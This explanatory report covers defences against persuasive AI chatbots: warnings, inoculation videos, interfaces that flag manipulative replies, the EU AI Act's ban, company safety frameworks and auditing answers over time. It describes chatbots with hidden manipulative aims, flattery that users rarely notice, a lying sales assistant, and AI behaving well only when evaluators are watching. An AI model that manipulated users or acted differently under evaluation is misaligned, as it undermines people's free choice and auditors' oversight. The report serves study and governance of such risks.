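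A warning's overall value depends on how often the chatbot is trying to mislead. Suppose that each conversation moves a person 8.4 points, as in Orchinik and Rand's studies, and that a warning blocks 48% of this, or 4 points, when the chatbot is trying to mislead. When Costello and colleagues told conspiracy believers that an accurate chatbot would try to change their minds, belief fell by about a sixth less than usual. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a warning would also reduce the effect of each accurate conversation by 1.4 points.

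| Of 100 conversations | Misleading movement prevented | Useful movement lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 misleading, 50 accurate | 50 × 4 = 200 points | 50 × 1.4 = 70 points |
| 10 misleading, 90 accurate | 10 × 4 = 40 points | 90 × 1.4 = 126 points |

On these assumptions, the warning does more good than harm only if more than about a quarter of conversations are misleading. Showing it in every chat would probably be a mistake, but showing it only with chatbots instructed to persuade would be well worth it.

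The owners of those chatbots also have the most reason to leave it out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who had read the instructions thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. They argue that disclosure should be binding and open to audit, because it depends on the owner telling the truth.

### Teaching people the tactics in advance

Before chatbots became a concern, psychologists were trying to prepare people for manipulation on social media. One method, called inoculation, is to warn people that someone may try to mislead them and show them a harmless example of how. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five 90-second videos with humorous, non-political examples of emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices,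 scapegoating and personal attacks.

After watching a video, people were better at recognising its tactic in invented posts, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They improved less at judging which posts to trust (0.10 to 0.32) and choosing what to share (0.10 to 0.22). The researchers also ran two of the videos as YouTube adverts and tested some viewers within a day. If half of people would have answered correctly without the video, the improvement was about 4 or 5 percentage points, just under the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worthwhile.

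All these tests asked people directly about the posts. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) used the emotional-language video but let people scroll, like and share as they normally would. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was invented to test that one tactic. It had no reliable effect on engagement when the feed included real posts, or posts that used other tactics as well.

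The lessons also fade, though perhaps slowly. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. A video about emotional language improved recognition by 0.30 standard deviations immediately and 0.23 after 29 days, but the paper also reports that the effects of videos lost significance within two weeks. An online game had a much larger effect at first (0.78), but it was no longer significant after nine days. Reminding people how the tactic works restored the video's effect, while reminding them only that misinformation is a threat didn't clearly help.

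This teaching targets the biases that particular tactics exploit. It should help most against a chatbot that relies on guilt or false choices, but recognising a tactic in a quiz is much easier than noticing it in the middle of useful advice.

### Marking tactics during a conversation

Software could detect manipulation on people's behalf. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface called DISARM on 488 Americans seeking advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions.

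After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. When users clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve.

People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with it moved 3.3, a reduction of 78%. None of the written warnings achieved a reduction that large. We can't attribute all of it to the tags, because everyone with DISARM also saw the notice and could read about the hidden aims. Judging by Orchinik and Rand's results, a notice alone might have achieved much of the reduction.

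DISARM also had an advantage it would lack in ordinary use, because the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply and the interface read the plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than expected by chance.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, used a classifier to check a chatbot's text for flattery, favouritism towards a brand, false claims of human feelings, content that went beyond what the user intended, and harmful advice. They assigned 150 people to five groups and had them plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics. People who had no help followed 71.7% of the chatbot's slanted recommendations, compared with 53.7% for people who were alerted at the moment of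 manipulation.

Alerts that also required a written response did no better, and a briefing beforehand had no significant effect. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either.

The alerts worked even though they didn't make people better at spotting manipulation. When asked to flag manipulative replies, 80% of participants flagged none. People flagged only 4% of the flattering replies, and flattery produced the highest rate of compliance, 77%. An alert may prompt people to reconsider a recommendation whether or not they understand the tactic.

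### Protection against many plausible claims

These protections work poorly against a chatbot that persuades by supplying information. Suppose a chatbot argues for a new reservoir in twenty calm sentences about rainfall, leaks and water bills, and six of the sentences are false. Someone trained to notice fear, flattery and scapegoating will find nothing to object to. When Gemini argued for a policy without instructions to manipulate, more than 90% of its replies contained no manipulative cues, so even a perfect detector of those cues would not have flagged them.

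People are poor at spotting false claims by feel, so checking helps. Few readers would check all twenty claims about the reservoir, but someone who properly checks five at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one of the six false ones. Finding one is reason enough to distrust the rest. Spot checks like this are a proposal, and they would miss a case that misleads with true statements.

People rarely check a chatbot's claims unprompted. Even with DISARM warning them, they asked the chatbot for sources or proof in only 1.1% of their messages. Professional fact-checks often fail to reach the people most vulnerable to misinformation, and a false claim can stay in memory after a correction, according to *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. Another AI can do the checking, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations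 build no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones, so people would have to keep asking.

In the British experiments, limiting the chatbot to shorter, slower replies meant it was no longer more persuasive than expert debaters. Shorter replies may make accurate information only slightly less persuasive, since halving their length didn't detectably weaken Costello and colleagues' corrections of conspiracy beliefs, though a tighter limit might. Users can already ask for brief answers, but nobody has shown that doing so protects them.

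Advice to wait before acting is also untested. It should help, because about 60% of a chatbot's effect on political opinions had faded a month later. A man who talks with a chatbot about moving his pension loses little by waiting a few weeks. By then he may feel less sure of whatever it told him, but he may also have forgotten the parts that were true.

Hearing both sides is the only one of these measures that would supply the facts a one-sided chatbot leaves out. Opposing arguments have often helped people judge factual questions, but those results don't show whether they would protect someone from a persuasive chatbot. DISARM's users asked for another perspective in 5.5% of their messages, and Smith and colleagues propose that interfaces should make such requests easier. However, a chatbot with a hidden goal can give a weak version of the other side, so a user would do better to ask a different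 company's model or a person who disagrees.

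## The EU ban on manipulative AI and companies' own limits

Users can ask another company's chatbot for a second opinion, but they can't see the first chatbot's instructions or stop its owner from changing them. Only a law or the companies' own rules can restrain the owner. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. AI companies have also set their own limits, though they disagree about what to limit.

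### What the ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act is about manipulative techniques, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b) is about exploiting particular vulnerable groups. A company breaks one of these bans only if it meets all four conditions:

1. It sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (a), or exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation (b).
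3. The aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how regulators should read each condition. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice, work below conscious awareness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only these techniques, and European Parliament amendments sought to add manipulation and deception. Without that change, the ban would hardly apply to chatbots, which persuade with words that anyone can read.

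Manipulative techniques undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or other weaknesses. The Act refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but the Commission holds that a system can meet this condition even if no human intended it to manipulate anyone. For example, a system might learn to manipulate people because manipulation earns good ratings in training on human feedback, much as GPT-4o may have learned to flatter people. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

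Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot's accidental errors may not count as deceptive if the company has warned users about them, added safeguards, and not offered the chatbot for sensitive uses such as elections. True statements may also count as deceptive, because the Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which a trader can mislead people by how it presents accurate information.

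Under Article 5(1)(b), people in extreme poverty count as vulnerable, and people with too much debt may too. Being lonely doesn't qualify someone as vulnerable, because anyone can be lonely, but a company that exploits people's loneliness could still break Article 5(1)(a).

A technique materially distorts behaviour under Article 5(1)(a) only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require proof of that impairment, since the groups it protects are already less able to defend themselves. Regulators normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the target group. The Court of Justice has accepted that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's judgement, so a company can't simply argue that a sensible person would have seen through the trick.

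The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators can act before it happens, but they need a plausible link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €140 million. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission tells regulators to interpret the bans narrowly.

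### Lawful persuasion

The ban allows ordinary persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its aims and accurate in its information. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as people can still evaluate what they hear and choose freely. This is broader than the earlier definition of rational persuasion, which relies on facts and reasons.

Several of the Commission's examples distinguish persuasion from manipulation by whether people know what the system is doing. An AI that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to serve them better, is using persuasion. An advertising system that secretly reads their emotions, and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy, is manipulating them. A language-learning app can even use subliminal techniques if its users have freely agreed to them.

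Other systems fall outside the ban because they do no serious harm. A therapeutic chatbot could use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, since the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits are large. A company could also send its staff fake phishing messages to teach them to be careful.

The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator and harms the other person. That test works poorly in politics. A campaigner can argue openly and accurately for a tax that will leave the listener worse off, and few people would call that manipulation.

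### Two invented systems

Suppose a city is about to vote on a road toll, and the owner of a popular chatbot secretly instructs it to slip accurate arguments for the toll into conversations about commuting. Suppose also that a furniture shop's AI sales assistant identifies customers who are behind on their debts and falsely tells them that only one sofa is left and that the price will go up at midnight. The sofa costs €1,200, and the shop offers a high-interest loan.

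| Condition | Toll chatbot | Sales assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Technique or vulnerability | Arguable: the aim is hidden, but the arguments are visible and accurate | Yes: it lies, and it singles out people in debt |
| Material distortion | Doubtful | Likely |
| Significant harm | Probably not | Probably, for a €1,200 loan |

The toll chatbot's owner clearly wants to change votes, and under the Act such an aim can be enough, even without proof that the chatbot has an effect. But the distortion has to be substantial. In the eight-week trial, hidden arguments for or against a basic income shifted votes in a hypothetical ballot by only about 1 percentage point.

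Even if a regulator accepted that the chatbot distorted people's decisions, it would struggle to show significant harm. A voter who supports a toll after reading a few accurate arguments hasn't lost any savings or become ill. But the Act also covers harm to other people and to groups, and the Commission recognises that individual harms can combine with harm to society. A regulator could therefore argue that secretly swinging a vote harms the whole city, though that would be a bold case to bring because regulators are supposed to interpret the ban narrowly.

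Whether the ban covers the sales assistant depends on the size of the loss. A €1,200 loan might cause someone already in debt to miss the rent, so the harm is probably significant. If the assistant told the same lie to sell a €15 lamp, the harm probably wouldn't be significant. The shop would still be subject to consumer law, which forbids misleading sales practices whether or not they cause significant harm.

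Which ban applies depends mostly on which customers the assistant targets. Article 5(1)(b) fits best if it singles out people in debt, while lying to everyone falls under Article 5(1)(a).

### When the harm is spread thinly

Suppose the assistant tells the lie about the lamp to five million people, and one million of them buy a lamp they would not otherwise have bought. Each buyer wastes only €15, but together they waste €15 million.

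The guidelines don't clearly settle this case. Under them, the number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant, but the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". This suggests that trivial losses to a million people don't add up to significant harm. The Commission's reference to cumulative effects clearly applies to repeated losses by the same person, such as a customer in debt who buys a lamp, a rug and forty other things because of invented deadlines.

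Political persuasion is even harder to fit into the ban. If a chatbot changes one vote in a hundred, nobody can identify the voter whose mind it changed, and that voter may not feel harmed. Regulators could still make a case for causation without identifying the voter, because the Commission lets them rely on scientific evidence about a system's likely effects. A randomised experiment could show that the chatbot changed opinions, but not that any individual suffered significant harm.

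Some of this gap is deliberate. A law that banned every small, hidden influence would cover much of advertising and require regulators to decide which political arguments were acceptable. But the gap makes the ban weakest against a system that affects many people slightly, which is how a widely used chatbot would be most likely to influence an election.

### Political advertising and the Code of Practice

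The EU's rules on political advertising fill part of the gap, because they restrict how campaigns target people whether or not anyone suffers significant harm. According to the Commission's guidelines, online political advertisers may not profile people using especially sensitive data, such as their health or religion. They can target adverts only with data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for that purpose. They must also disclose how the targeting works, including any use of AI.

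These rules suit a campaign that pays to show different adverts to different voters. They suit the toll chatbot less well, because its owner might not need any personal data. The chatbot could wait for users to mention their commute.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies with the most advanced models that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including strategic attempts to change the beliefs or behaviour of large populations. This commitment is closer to the toll case than Article 5 is, because companies have to consider the effect on a population before anyone can point to a victim, although they do most of the assessing themselves.

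### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for models that might cause severe harm. Under the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably cause severe harm on a large scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

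Google uses tests with human participants to measure how close a model is to the threshold, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The Gemini experiment described earlier is an example, but the framework gives no cutoff for such results, so readers can't tell how many more people's minds Gemini would have to change to reach the threshold.

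If a model comes close to the threshold, Google studies the risk and draws up a response. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google can release it only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The body must have a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. Google involves outside experts "as needed", so it decides when to consult them.

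One provision could weaken the threshold. When Google judges the remaining risk, it can consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since a second manipulative model adds less danger than the first. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

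Google's threshold also covers only severe harm. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe, and applied it to weapons and to models that might escape human control, but not to manipulation. A chatbot that slightly shifted opinions about a toll would fall far below Google's threshold, and Article 5 probably wouldn't cover it either.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

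OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework and rated it on a scale from "low" to "critical". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list. The company now tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion is usually neither instantaneous nor irreversible. Chatbots' effects on opinion mostly faded within months, although an election result is much harder to undo.

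Fortune (2025) reported that some critics drew attention to the removal. The framework no longer requires extra safeguards before release just because a model is unusually persuasive. That may change, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is revising the framework, mainly because of cybersecurity.

OpenAI now relies on rules about how people use its models. Its *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from manipulating or deceiving people, exploiting their vulnerabilities, or using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. Customers who break the rules can lose access but can appeal.

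OpenAI bans only some uses of ChatGPT in political campaigning. Under its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a candidate can ask ChatGPT to draft a speech, brainstorm slogans or summarise a poll. A campaign can't use it to produce messages on a large scale, decide which voter should receive which message, or run a public chatbot like the one that texted voters in Wisconsin. The ban still applies if a human reviews each personalised message before it goes out.

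A rule like this works only as well as it is enforced. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation tested an earlier version of the ban with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and needed about five minutes to produce personalised adverts for a US election. OpenAI says its detection has improved since 2024. Even so, if a campaign spreads its requests over many accounts, it is hard to tell any one of them from a student's request for an advert.

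Usage policies also restrict customers, while the toll chatbot's instructions came from its owner. For ChatGPT, OpenAI makes the relevant promise in the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the model's design should keep it from manipulating users or hiding relevant facts to nudge them towards a view. The company doesn't accept political adverts, and it tests its models for political bias, but it writes and runs the test itself and decides what to do about the result.

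In September 2025, Anthropic replaced its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower ban on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters. The new policy allows more ordinary political work than OpenAI's rule and concentrates on uses that most people would object to. Like OpenAI, Anthropic mostly has to find violations itself.

Google's approach measures a model's effect on people before release, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage rules don't require. But those rules apply to existing models and to harm well below a catastrophe. A company could easily adopt both.

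### Comparing a chatbot's answers over time

Neither the law nor these policies would let a user discover that a chatbot had begun to favour the toll. Each person sees only their own conversations, where one favourable remark about a toll looks like an ordinary opinion. Outside auditors could find the pattern by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and keeping the answers.

Suppose that 50% of its answers about the toll lean in favour before an update and 55% do afterwards. If the auditors collected 100 answers before the update and 100 after, a gap of at least 5 points would appear by chance about half the time. With 1,000 answers before and after, a gap that large would appear by chance in only about one comparison in 40. No ordinary user could collect that many answers, but an auditor could do it cheaply.

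Comparing answers over time also avoids arguing about what a neutral answer would be. People won't agree on how many favourable answers a toll deserves, but they can more easily agree that a sudden change needs an explanation, especially if nothing new has happened in the city and other companies' chatbots haven't changed. This check would miss a slant that was there from the beginning, so auditors would have to look for that by comparing companies.

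The audits would need to resemble ordinary use. Because sycophancy varies with how people access the model and with their history, auditors would have to test the consumer apps using accounts with different histories. They would also need to ask about commuting and household budgets, because a model that covertly persuades users may not try to when asked directly about the toll.

A company could try to recognise auditors and show them a less manipulative version of its AI. The Commission treats a similar trick, an AI system behaving well only during evaluation, as an example of deception. Auditors can make it harder for a company to fool them by changing their wording and asking volunteers to donate real conversations.

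People with access inside the company can check things that outsiders can't. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors with that kind of access could, if their agreement allowed it, read a chatbot's hidden instructions and find out who had changed them. Outside audits would still be useful because a model can develop a slant that isn't in its instructions, as happened when chatbots made more inaccurate claims in support of right-leaning candidates.

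Publishing the results could restrain a company even when its chatbot breaks no law. A regulator has to show significant harm before it can fine the toll chatbot's owner, but a newspaper can run a story with just the two sets of answers. Users who read it can switch to another chatbot before the vote.
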